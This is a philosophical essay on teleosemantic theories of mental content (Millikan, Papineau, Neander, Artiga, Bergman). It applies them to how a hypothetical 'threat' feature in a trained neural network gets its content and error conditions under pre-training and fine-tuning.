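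Dretske, whose earlier theory relied on information alone, later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He noticed that this function can be hard to specify. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can steer them upwards instead, which kills them. The magnets are in error if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Functions therefore allow for error, but we still have to specify the function exactly. The two best-developed versions of teleosemantics do this differently.

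### What must be true for the consumer to succeed

Ruth Millikan's theory places every representation between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, as when the visual system produces a signal and the system that controls the muscles responds to it.

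To find the content, we work backwards from the consumer. Diving has the function of getting beavers away from danger, so we look at the past occasions when it did this and so helped to preserve the habit. Millikan calls the conditions on those occasions "Normal", with a capital N because they need not be usual. For the dive to be worthwhile on those occasions, the splash had to correspond to danger at that place and time, so that is what the splash means.

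The correspondence has to hold for a whole system of signals. A honeybee's waggle dance leads other bees to nectar because its direction and length correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. This one rule gives every dance its content, including dances no bee has performed before.

Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the purpose of B is to achieve some end E. According to Papineau, R then represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E, regardless of what usually causes R.

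To apply this to the threat feature, suppose it has a consumer, a later part of the network that makes the model refuse a request when the feature is active. Suppose also that training preserved this arrangement because it kept the model from helping people write threats. The refusals then served their purpose only when there was a threat, so the feature's content is *threat*, and its 200 firings on figures of speech are errors.

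One worry about the theory is that success depends on too many things. A frog needs oxygen and gravity to catch a fly, but its visual signal surely doesn't represent them. Defenders reply that only conditions specific to the signal count, and oxygen is present with or without the signal. Infection is harder to exclude. A frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, or from catching a good one just before a crow eats the frog, so on this theory the signal seems to mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*.

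Millikan replies that the producer must be able to pick up on whatever the signal represents, and nothing in the light reaching a frog's eye carries information about infections or crows. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) reports Manolo Martínez's argument that producers generally can detect such specific conditions in the relevant sense. That seems right if detecting a condition only means responding to something that makes it more probable. A small moving speck makes food more likely, and it makes uninfected food more likely too. If detection means telling one case from another, frogs can't detect food either, because they also snap at pellets. Millikan needs a sense of "detect" that lies between the two.

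Papineau proposes another restriction, to the function specific to each system. The heart pumps blood, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive, but only pumping is specific to the heart. If oxygen doesn't circulate, the fault may lie with the lungs. Likewise, the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, because other systems swallow and digest them. The signal therefore means *flying insect* and not *nutrients* or *something that will help me reproduce*. Bergman objects that no other system in the frog checks for poison, so the specific function might equally be to catch non-poisonous insects.

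### What the producer was there to respond to

Karen Neander's theory starts from the other end. A visual system has what Neander calls response functions: it has the job of going into a certain state when something of a certain kind causes it to. A perceptual state R represents C on this theory if

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. wherever selection also favoured producing R in response to something nearer along the causal path, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

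The second clause solves the distality problem. A frog's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way around, so its states represent objects.

The first clause distinguishes Neander's view from Millikan's. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestors had. Frogs have been sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but never to how nutritious something is or whether it is biologically a fly. Neander therefore concludes that the frog's state means *small, dark, moving thing*. This fits the usual explanation of perception in vision science, in which an animal represents an object's visible surface before anything deeper.

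Neander offers this only as a theory of perceptual states. It couldn't cover thoughts about the future, for example, because future events don't cause present thoughts. Critics also question whether the second clause is consistent with the first.

If the threat feature's content is *violent wording*, the obvious candidate on Neander's approach, then all 290 firings are correct. But the feature fires on 90% of threats and only 50% of figurative uses, so it must be sensitive to something besides violent vocabulary, perhaps whether the verb has a living target. If training favoured it for responding to that combination, then "how do I kill this process?" is an error even on Neander's theory, because a process isn't alive. So basing content on the producer doesn't automatically make every false alarm correct. We would have to find out which pattern of wording training favoured the feature for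 detecting.

### Which of the frog's snaps are mistakes

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues recorded from nerve fibres that run from the frog's eye to its brain. One group of fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of the frog's habitat, but it picked out small moving things so well that the team was tempted to call its members "bug perceivers", according to Lettvin, quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*. Their article also reports that a frog will starve surrounded by motionless food and will leap at any small thing that moves. The label "bug perceivers" went beyond the evidence, and labels such as "threat" may do the same.

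Philosophers have mostly discussed an inner state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue. What counts as a mistake depends on what that state means.

| What the frog snaps at | If the state means "small, dark, moving thing" | If it means "fly" | If it means "frog food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small edible beetle in flight | Correct | Error | Correct |
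| A poisonous fly | Correct | Correct | Error |
| A lead pellet | Correct | Error | Error |
| A researcher's hand | Error | Error | Error |

Neander's theory gives the first reading and Millikan's gives the last. Papineau's "flying insect" is close to "fly" but would also make the beetle a correct case. The hand is a real example, because frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch hands and even their own limbs. Neander's reading therefore allows for error, although on that reading a healthy frog that swallows a pellet hasn't made one.

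Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu is an argument for Neander's side. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things trigger in the kimu means that no snorf are nearby. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

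Papineau replies that we are reading too much into the story. If the state does nothing except get kimu away from snorf, it isn't so odd to say it represents safety from snorf. It seems odd because we imagine creatures with general-purpose vision, which could also use the state to find apples or avoid blood. But in such creatures the state would have several consumers, and redness might well be the condition that made all of them succeed.

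This matters for neural networks because many later components can use the same feature. If only a refusal mechanism uses the threat feature, Millikan's approach supports the content *threat*. If other components also use it to continue crime novels, translate insults and judge the tone of a review, the condition that suits all of them may be closer to *violent wording*. So the two theories may agree about a widely used feature even though they disagree about the frog.

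### False alarms that pay

Neander argues against counting a frog's snap at a pellet as a mistake. A healthy frog that does this is working as evolution shaped it to, so it seems strange to call the response an error. Healthy people often make mistakes too, but Neander attributes these to learning and inference, in which a good method can lead to a false conclusion, whereas the frog's response is presumably innate.

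Papineau rejects the assumption behind this argument. Even in a healthy animal, a part can fail to do its job because the surroundings are unhelpful. On this view, falsehood and malfunction are separate. A healthy frog's detector is wrong when the frog takes a pellet for an insect, and a broken alarm that is stuck on is right if it happens to be ringing during a fire.

A detector that works properly can even be wrong most of the time. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear the call that other vervets give for eagles. Papineau asks us to suppose that they also give this call for clouds and aeroplanes, so often that most calls are false. The habit is still worth having, because a needless glance takes very little effort and a missed eagle may be fatal. But looking up at a cloud brings no benefit. The call exists because of the occasions when there was an eagle, so it still means *eagle*.

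We can work out how often such a detector may be wrong. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed threat costs 10, and let p be the chance that an input contains a threat. Firing has an expected cost of 1 − p, and staying silent has an expected cost of 10p. Firing is therefore cheaper if

10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9%.

In the running example, 31% of the inputs on which the feature fires contain threats, so most of its firings are false if its content is *threat*. Of the 210 violently worded inputs on which it doesn't fire, 10 contain threats, or about 5%. As long as the feature can only separate inputs into these two groups, firing on the first and staying silent on the second works best if missing a threat is between about 2.2 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

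The false alarms carry a total penalty of 200 and the 10 missed threats a penalty of 100, which makes 300. A feature that never fired would incur a penalty of 1,000. A cautious feature that caught only 60 threats but raised no false alarms would incur 400. Selection based on these penalties would therefore favour the feature that is usually wrong when it fires over the cautious feature that never is.

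A high rate of false alarms doesn't show that a feature is broken, or that "threat" is the wrong label for it. More training with the same penalties for errors won't necessarily remove the false alarms, because the network would have to learn a better way to distinguish threats from figures of speech.

But the calculation doesn't prove that the content is *threat* either. Neander could describe the same feature as correctly detecting a pattern of wording that is worth acting on. Bergman reports an analysis by Martínez in which a state is more likely to be true if its content is closer to what triggers it, but each true state has a higher value if its content is closer to what makes the response useful. In the example, if the feature means *violent wording*, every firing is true, but a true firing saves an average of only (90 × 10 − 200 × 1) / 290, or about 2.4 units, compared with silence.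 If it means *threat*, a true firing saves 10. The average value of all 290 firings is about 2.4 units whichever content we choose, because renaming the content doesn't change what the feature does. The calculation can explain why training would keep the feature, but we can't use it to decide which of the two contents the feature has.

A belief can sometimes serve a function because it is false. Papineau considers the suggestion that most people overrate their social standing and that this keeps them enterprising. He answers that an item can have two functions, as large earlobes might help with both hearing and cooling, and that a belief's content depends only on its function of guiding action towards what the person wants. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win the $100 prize still needs their belief about their popularity to be true. This answer works for beliefs because we know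 which function is relevant to their content, but in an unfamiliar network it might be hard to tell which of a feature's useful effects is relevant.

### Properties that always occur together

Jerry Fodor objected to teleosemantics as well as to causal theories. Suppose that flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond. Every snap that fed a frog was then aimed at something that was both a fly and a small, dark, moving thing. We can say that evolution favoured frogs that detected flies, or that it favoured frogs that detected small, dark, moving things, and no fact about which frogs survived will decide between the two descriptions. If the content depends on which description we prefer, teleosemantics hasn't explained it.

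Neander and Millikan can both answer this. The frog's visual system was sensitive to darkness and movement even if only flies had them, and frogs benefited from food even if all of it was dark and moving. But their answers differ, even when these properties don't occur together. The detector responded to specks, which let the frog catch flies, which fed the frog, which helped it reproduce. Each step is part of the reason frogs have the detector. In a similar example from Neander, an altered form of haemoglobin increased antelopes' uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found better pasture and survived. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects.

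Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates the distality problem from a problem about different properties of one thing, such as being a fly, being small enough to swallow and being nutritious. Artiga thinks that Millikan's appeal to the consumer deals with distality, since light doesn't nourish frogs. It doesn't deal with the second problem, because all three properties helped the frog to succeed.

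Martínez tries to solve this by looking at why the properties occur together. Flies are reliably small, dark and nutritious because of their shared biology, and without a stable link like this no detector could have acquired its function. He takes the content to be the natural kind that links the properties, using a theory on which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. To avoid absurdly large contents (on one theory the whole Earth is a self-regulating cluster), he chooses the smallest cluster that includes all the rival properties, so the frog's state means *fly*.

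This gives a natural answer for flies, but Artiga points out that the procedure doesn't exclude patterns of light, which also reliably accompany flies. Also, not everything an animal can represent is a cluster of this sort, and redness probably isn't one. Threats might be, since people who want to frighten somebody tend to combine violent words with a victim and a demand. But many labels researchers give to features, such as "sarcasm" or "the word 'the' in legal text", would need a different treatment.

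Artiga keeps Millikan's consumer but replaces the cluster with a rule about explanation. Of the properties needed to explain the consumer's past success, Artiga chooses the one that best explains why the others occur together. In one test case, a dragonfly has neurons that fire when a small target moves across its view, and it catches its prey in about 95% of attempts. If it ate only mosquitoes, the relevant properties would include *mosquito*, *small*, *flying* and *nutritious*. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, flies and is nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. Artiga chooses *mosquito* because it explains the most other properties.

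The same rule favours *threat* in the running example, provided that the refusal mechanism owed its past success to threats. An intention to frighten explains why a text contains violent words, addresses a victim and makes a demand, whereas the violent words don't explain the demand. The rule doesn't require threats to be a natural kind, which is a clear improvement on Martínez's account.

Artiga's proposal doesn't always produce a single answer. Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and Artiga accepts that the content is then something like *mosquito or aphid or leafhopper*. Only causes that helped the consumer can join the list, which excludes pellets, so the disjunction problem doesn't return. If refusals had also succeeded by blocking incitement and abuse, the threat feature might mean *threat or incitement or abuse*, and it would still be wrong about the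 frozen program. The notion of a best explanation is the weaker point, because Artiga assumes that there is an objective fact about which explanation is best, and we would need some way to discover it.

### Living with more than one content

Bergman doubts that we need a single answer. In the 2021 paper, he observes that experts disagree about the frog even before they theorize, with some finding *food* the obvious content and others finding it absurd. Yet nobody suggests that the frog's state represents distant helicopters. He argues that the best explanation is that the state has several contents, all within definite limits. *Food* makes better sense of the frog's behaviour, while *speck* better describes what it can distinguish, and neither of these is the only real purpose of attributing content.

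Others accept less indeterminacy. Artiga argues that if we allow it for the frog, we may have to allow it for many unconscious states in human brains, even though cognitive science treats their contents as definite. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, holds that some indeterminacy is real but local, and that most of what selection produces has a purpose that is definite within narrow limits.

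Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, works out what it would mean to accept that a state has several contents. He calls the set of contents that a theory allows for a state its "indeterminacy profile". When a frog snaps successfully, a speck passes and casts an image on the retina, the frog's brain goes into the state, the tongue shoots out and intercepts the speck, and the frog swallows it, and the speck turns out to be an insect that nourishes the frog. A new snap can resemble this sequence in some respects and not in others, so correctness becomes a matter of degree.

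This view allows the threat feature to represent both *violent wording* and *threat*. The feature is right in both respects on 90 inputs, and right in one but wrong in the other on 200. If it fired on a cake recipe, it would be wrong in both. This is probably the most defensible description when all we know is that the feature was useful because violent wording was a sign of threats. It also suggests that researchers who argue over the two labels may be asking different questions, one about how the network processes text and the other about why the result is useful.

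One difficulty for the view is that philosophers usually take truth to be all or nothing, so Bergman has to separate correctness from truth. Another is that his simplest version allows *image on the retina* as one of the frog's contents, which almost nobody accepts, and he leaves that problem open. In the 2021 paper he also supported the view by comparing it to vagueness, since "tall" is a useful word even though it has no exact boundary. But in 2024 he concludes that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon, so the case for several contents has to rest on how well they explain behaviour and our disagreements about it.

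An operator who accepts several contents still has to decide what to do about the alarm. A programmer's question is harmless even if the feature was right about its wording. If the alarm is meant to catch threats, the operator has to judge it by whether there was a threat.

### What we would need to know about a learned detector

To apply any of these theories to a feature in a network, we would first have to find the feature's consumers. Two features with the same activations may differ in content if one only drives refusals and the other also helps predict the next word of a crime novel. If nothing later in the network uses a feature, it has no consumer, so it has no content on Millikan's theory, however closely it tracks threats.

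We would also need the feature's history. The 290 firings are the same whether training kept the feature because it detected threats, because it detected violent verbs, or only because it came along with something else useful. In the last case, it resembles the thumping of the heart. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the finished network's activations, but we might be able to with evidence about how the feature developed and which of its effects made training keep it.

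Finally, we would need to know how much the feature's errors raised the loss during training. The ratio of 10 to 1 was an assumption, and if a missed threat had raised the loss only twice as much as a false alarm, firing on these 290 inputs would not have reduced the loss overall. If the feature survived training anyway, it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by predicting words that are equally common after threats and after questions about frozen programs. Confusing the two would then not have raised the loss, and there would be little reason to think that the feature had the function of telling them apart.

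## Whether training gives features functions

Natural selection shaped the frog's prey detector over many generations, whereas training adjusts a single neural network. Developers start with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, and change them in small steps until the network's outputs are good enough. If a feature of the finished network has an etiological function, that function must come from training. Training would then have to resemble selection closely enough to give features functions, and we would have to know what it selects for.

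### Functions from learning

Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), was about learning within a single life. Many states inside an animal indicate something about its surroundings without having the function of indicating it. Suppose some state in a rat's brain occurs whenever a tone sounds, but at first has no effect on what the rat does. The rat then finds that pressing a lever after the tone brings food, and soon it presses the lever at every tone. Learning has connected the state to the movement because the state indicated the tone. Dretske calls this recruiting an indicator. From then on the state has the function of indicating the tone, so it is wrong if a passing siren triggers it.

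In Dretske's earlier theory, a state meant whatever information it carried during the learning period. In his later theory, it means only the information that explains why learning gave the state its present effects. This weakens Fodor's objection about the student who mistakes a fox for a dog. A fox might have triggered the student's state at any point during learning, but if only responses to dogs earned approval, only those responses explain why learning kept the state. In the same way, a threat feature could have fired on figures of speech throughout training and still represent threats.

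Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from the behaviour of the whole system. A system has a "task function" if it produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions, and if a stabilizing process has favoured that outcome in the past. Reaching for an object is an example. If an experimenter secretly moves the target while a person's eyes are jumping from one point to another, the hand changes course and still reaches it. People who put on goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left miss by nearly that much to the right at first, but after several attempts they hit the target again. A ball that shakes itself will also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it doesn't count, because it shakes in the same way whatever its circumstances.

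The stabilizing processes are natural selection, contribution to an organism's survival, and learning from feedback. Shea lists them individually because a simpler definition would assign functions to too many things. For example, Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function of doing F if it is there because it does F. By that definition, a leaking gas hose would have the function of leaking if it kept leaking because the gas poisoned everyone who came to repair it.

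Shea's account also requires internal components that stand in usable relations to the world and whose interaction produces the outcome. We find what a feature represents by working out what task the network performs and then asking which of the feature's relations explains the network's success. Suppose that a chatbot's task is to refuse requests for threats and answer everything else. It refuses requests for ransom notes, menacing emails and threats in French, so the outcome is fairly robust. The feature correlates better with violent wording than with threats, but only the correlation with threats directly explains why the refusals succeed. The correlation with wording helps only because violent wording is a sign of a threat. The content is then *threat*, and the 200 firings on figures of speech are errors.

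That conclusion depends on what we took the task to be. To see whether training supports it, we need to look at how training keeps a feature.

### How gradient descent keeps a feature

Developers train a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. In pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, the loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. When this loss falls by 0.5, the right token has become about 1.65 times as probable, for example 49% instead of 30%.

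Gradient descent works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the average loss, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Take a weight w that affects the loss only through one feature, whose activation on input x is a(x). Its update is

change in w = −η × average over x of [∂L(x)/∂a(x) × ∂a(x)/∂w]

where η sets the size of the step. The term ∂L(x)/∂a(x) is how much the loss on this input would change if the feature were slightly more active. The term ∂a(x)/∂w is how much this weight affects the feature's activation on that input. Inputs on which more activity would lower the loss push the feature up, inputs on which it would raise the loss push the feature down, and the weight moves according to the average. (In practice, developers take the average over a small random batch of inputs at each step.)

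If we add up these small effects as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, we get the total saving from having the feature fire. Suppose that firing saves 0.5 units of loss on each of the 90 threats and costs 0.1 units on each of the 200 figurative uses. The net saving is

90 × 0.5 − 200 × 0.1 = 45 − 20 = 25 units

or 0.0025 units per input over the whole set of 10,000. That is small, but it is positive, so training will tend to keep the feature unless the network finds a cheaper way to make the same saving. The feature exists because of what it does on threats. It survived in spite of its firings on figures of speech, so on an etiological theory those firings are errors, like a vervet's eagle call at a cloud.

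Other costs and benefits would give other results.

| Effect of firing on each figurative use | Total on 90 threats | Total on 200 figurative uses | Net saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.1 | 45 | −20 | 25 | The feature survives because of threats |
| Costs 0.3 | 45 | −60 | −15 | Training weakens or removes the feature |
| Saves 0.1 | 45 | 20 | 65 | The feature survives partly because of figurative uses |
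| No figurative uses in training | 45 | 0 | 45 | The savings fit both contents |

The break-even cost is 45/200, or 0.225 units for each figurative use.

If the benign firings also reduce loss, they are hard to call errors, because they contributed 20 of the 65 units of loss reduction that led training to keep the feature. This supports the broader content but doesn't establish it. The feature might make words such as "dead" and "die" more probable, and these words appear both after threats and in answers about frozen programs. A single condition, violent wording, would then explain the whole reduction. But the feature might instead help with threats by predicting pleas for mercy and with software questions by predicting "terminate". These are separate benefits, so the feature might have two functions. There is also no agreed share of the reduction above which a side benefit becomes part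 of the content, though it would be strange if a single useful firing on a joke changed what the feature meant.

If figurative uses never occurred in training, the feature's response to them never helped or harmed the network. All the threats were violently worded, so *threat* and *violent wording* explain equally well how the feature helped the network. A theorist could still choose between them on other grounds, such as Artiga's rule about which property best explains the rest, but not from the record of gains and losses. This situation is realistic for anything that appeared after training ended, such as new slang or a game with a move called "murder", but not for questions about frozen programs, which are common online.

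### What a finished network still shows

It might seem that we could measure a feature's contribution by looking at the gradient in the finished network. But training stops changing a weight when the pushes on it cancel out. Suppose that a single weight scales the feature's activation on all 290 inputs by a factor s, that the saving on threats is 70s − 25s² because stronger activation brings diminishing returns, and that the cost on figurative uses is 20s. The net saving is

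(70s − 25s²) − 20s = 50s − 25s²

This is greatest at s = 1, where it equals the 25 units from before and the slope is zero. A researcher who looked only at the average gradient could conclude that the feature did nothing, although switching it off would worsen performance by 25 units.

The separate gradients are more informative. At s = 1, the threats push the activation up with a total strength of 20, and the figurative uses push it down with the same strength. The loss on a question about a frozen program would still fall if the feature were less active. This is useful evidence that the firing is an error by the standard of the training, and anyone with the network and a sample of its training data can collect it. If the loss on such questions would rise, it is much less plausible to call the firing an error.

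The update rule suggests why training would leave these errors in place, even though a feature that fired only on threats would save at least 45 units instead of 25. If every weight that reduces the activation on figurative uses also reduces it on threats, training can't correct the errors without weakening the response to threats. The network needs a weight that affects the two differently, such as a connection that suppresses the feature when the input shows signs of software. The network may be using those weights for something else, or training may stop before they develop. The extra 20 units are only 0.002 per input, and there may be many larger savings elsewhere.

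Developers who save copies of the network during training can also check what the feature contributed earlier. This matters when a feature's use has changed, as with the neuron Cammarata tracked, which fired first on the letters "iy" and later on the phrase "do it yourself". The neuron may have first appeared because it fired on "iy", but training kept it because it fired on "do it yourself".

### Success at what?

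So far we have treated a lower loss as success without asking what the network succeeds at. In pre-training, a feature that fires on threats lowers the loss by helping the network predict the next words, perhaps a demand for money or a plea, not by protecting anybody. Strictly, then, the feature would represent *text that continues the way threats do*. Firing on a threat in a novel would be correct, provided that novelists write threats realistically.

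Whether training on text can do any better than this is disputed. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can. For an internal state to be about something in the world, they say, it must carry information about that thing, and selection must have favoured the state because carrying that information helped. The information can arrive indirectly. People write about dogs and rainstorms because they have encountered them, so text carries information about the world, and a network trained on text picks it up. Humans learn about quarks and ancient cities in much the same way, though we don't depend on other people's reports for everything.

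The condition about selection is harder to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer that training retains weights that reduce prediction errors, much as evolution retains traits that improve fitness. They admit an important difference, that mutations are random while gradient descent moves weights in a direction that lowers the loss. They don't think this matters, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That seems right about functions. Even if mutations had favoured better hearts, hearts would still be there because they pump blood.

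Goldstein and Levinstein reply that even if a network's only goal is to predict words, representing the world could be an efficient way to do it. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a network predict the text of a physics textbook. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so keeping track of the situation can take fewer resources than memorizing the descriptions.

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Othello. As Goldstein and Levinstein recount, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without the rules or a board. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When they changed the internal board state, the model predicted different moves. A model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did equally well on those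 games. Coelho Mollo and Millière take such results as a reason to think that prediction alone can sometimes give a state the function of tracking something beyond text. A state that marks a square as white when it is black would then misrepresent the board.

But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the transcripts contain only legal moves. Legal moves and likely moves are almost the same, so a network that tracks the board will also predict the text. On the internet, the likely statement is often not the true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore make their claim about pre-training more tentatively, and mainly for domains with strict rules.

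### Features that predict false text

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses this gap to distinguish pre-training from later training. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody heard about it for a while. A network that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would now give a false answer, but it would predict text as well as before because people would still write "Warsaw". Pre-training changes weights when the predicted word differs from the one in the text, whether or not the text is true, so it doesn't select against falsehoods that people are likely to write.

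Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, can select against false answers. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Williams argues that this training makes answers more or less likely because of what they mean, and that the network can therefore acquire the task of giving true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière also regard fine-tuning as their most straightforward case. A state that persists because it helps the network answer accurately has a standard of success that depends on how the world is.

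We can compare these views using a feature that helps to predict a mistake. Suppose that it fires after "the capital of Australia is" in carelessly written forum posts and makes "Sydney" more probable. The next word often is "Sydney", so the feature saves loss. (The capital is Canberra.)

For Williams, this is a success if the network has only been pre-trained, and the feature isn't wrong about Australia merely because the text is. If the same feature makes a fine-tuned chatbot tell a user that the capital is Sydney, the chatbot has failed at one of its tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions give a similar result. Pre-training kept the feature because it carried information about what some people write, which is a fact about the world but doesn't settle which city is Australia's capital. The false answer would count against the feature only after further training for accuracy.

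Goldstein and Levinstein's idea of a means to an end allows a more elaborate account, in which a network could imitate a misinformed writer by representing the real capital, representing the writer as ignorant of it, and adjusting its prediction. The feature that favours "Sydney" would then correctly represent the writer's mistake. Williams accepts that a pre-trained network could work this way, with a true map of capitals as an intermediate step, but points out that it could also go straight from one word to the other using statistics about which words occur together.

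The philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks word embeddings, the vectors a network uses for words, represent the contexts in which those words occur. If he is right, a vector that associates "Sydney" with sentences about capitals is accurate as long as people use the word in such sentences. The vector would misrepresent only if it associated "Sydney" with contexts where the word doesn't occur.

So none of these views treats a feature as mistaken simply because it predicts a falsehood in pre-training. They differ over whether anything else in the network represents Australia. We therefore can't count the threat feature's firing on a bluff or a hoax as an error just because nobody was in danger. If the text after a bluff continues as it would after a real threat, the feature did what pre-training kept it for. It didn't do this if it fired on "how do I kill this process?" and made the network expect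 a plea for mercy when the next words were "open the task manager".

Fine-tuning doesn't fully settle the standard either. The raters in Williams's example might not have heard about Kraków, and would then prefer "Warsaw". Truth affects the training only through what raters believe and what the reward model has learned from them. One could therefore describe the selected outcome as *answers that raters accept*. A defender can reply that raters usually accept answers because they are true, and that their mistakes are exceptions, like the pellets a frog takes for flies. This reply is good where raters are reliable, but weaker on subjects where they share a misconception.

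The two stages of training may also support different contents. Pre-training might keep the threat feature because it predicts words common to threats and software questions, and fine-tuning might then attach a refusal to it. The feature's history would support *violent wording*, while the refusal's history would support *threat*. It would then be most natural to locate the error in the connection between them, which treats violent wording as a threat. To test this, we would have to check how much fine-tuning changed the feature itself and how much it changed only what the network does with it.

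Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents of a network's states don't match any human concept. The category most useful for reducing loss might include threats, medical emergencies and the last chapters of thrillers, because similar words follow all of them. Both of our labels for the feature would then be wrong, and we would have to work out its error conditions without a convenient English word for the category.

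### When a correspondence counts

Williams mainly discusses structures rather than single features. The activations a network produces for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" differ from each other roughly as the colours themselves do, so the network contains something like a map of colour. Similarly, the distances between features for threats, insults, jokes and software questions might match the differences in how harmful these kinds of text are. That match alone may not show that the network represents harmfulness.

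But such correspondences are easy to find. Distances between activations in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. And a network's map of colours could be a by-product of a map of colour words, since the way people use the words reflects the colours. Williams follows Shea in requiring that later processing be sensitive to the relations between the internal states, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the relations between the things the states supposedly represent.

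There is some evidence for the sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that language models asked for the capital of Poland add a particular vector to their activations, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the vector is not the whole mechanism, but the result suggests that the relation between the activations affects the output.

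To test whether success depends on the match, Williams proposes altering the network's internal map in two ways. One change would bring it closer to the real relation between countries and capitals, and the other would bring it closer to the statistics of words, in which "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Whichever change improves performance more shows which correspondence the network uses. Performance has to be measured by whether the network predicts probable words if it has only been pre-trained, and by whether it gives true answers if developers fine-tuned it for truthfulness.

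An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this. They pushed a model's activations for a city away from the values that matched its real coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the country the city is in. Williams has reservations because the researchers scored the answers against the truth, although their models had only learned to predict text, and because they didn't alter the match with word statistics for comparison. The same test would work for our features. If moving "figurative violence" away from "threat" improved the chatbot's refusals more than moving it closer to other violent wording did, we would have reason to think the arrangement represents harm and not vocabulary.

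### Which distinctions prediction preserves

Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that prediction can favour representing the world leaves open when it does. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives an exact condition. Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far, Y the next token, and X the code that a network uses for the state of the world. The code may merge several states into one. The lowest average loss that the network can reach with this code is

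H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the network represented the state of the world exactly. The second is the extra loss from giving different states the same code. Dalla Riva proves that this loss is zero if and only if states that share a code lead to the same next-token probabilities in practically every context in training.

For example, suppose that people often write "I'm going to kill him", that a fifth of them mean it, and that the network's code either does or doesn't separate the serious writers from the others. Suppose also that the next word is "tonight" half the time if the writer is serious and never if not, and that nothing else about the next word differs. A network that merges the two kinds of writer has to predict "tonight" with a probability of 10% every time. Writing H(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, about an event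 with probability p, its extra loss is

H(0.1) − [0.2 × H(0.5) + 0.8 × H(0)] = 0.469 − 0.2 = 0.269 bits

each time the sentence occurs. If serious and joking writers always continued in the same way, merging them would cost nothing.

This explains the Polish example. Until news of the new capital spreads, people write what they wrote before the move. The two states of the world produce the same text, so distinguishing them wouldn't improve a network's predictions. Training on prediction favours tracking differences in the world only to the extent that they appear in the training text.

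Dalla Riva also derives two ways a network can fall short. Under pressure to keep its code simple, a network will first drop the distinctions that reduce loss the least. And a network that is optimal for its training text can still do badly in use if the new contexts depend on differences that the old ones didn't reveal. For example, a threat feature that developed on crime reports could fail on a programmers' forum. Further training can add distinctions that the network's weights have merged, if it makes them matter more, but putting more examples in the prompt doesn't.

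Small experiments support the mathematics. Dalla Riva used translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, and treated the language of the text as the state of the world. In one set of exact calculations, a lossless code had to separate more groups of languages as contexts were added, and the number rose from one to two, three and then five. The extra loss matched the formula.

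However, the theorem is about the best possible code and doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. It also treats the code as a function of the state of the world. A real language model receives only text, so it can tell a serious writer from a joker only if something earlier in the text indicates which one is writing. And a code is a property of the whole network. The threat feature could merge threats with software questions while a separate software feature keeps them apart, and the network would perform just as well. We can therefore learn from the theorem which differences a good network must mark somewhere, but not which of its features are in error.

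### Selection of networks and of features

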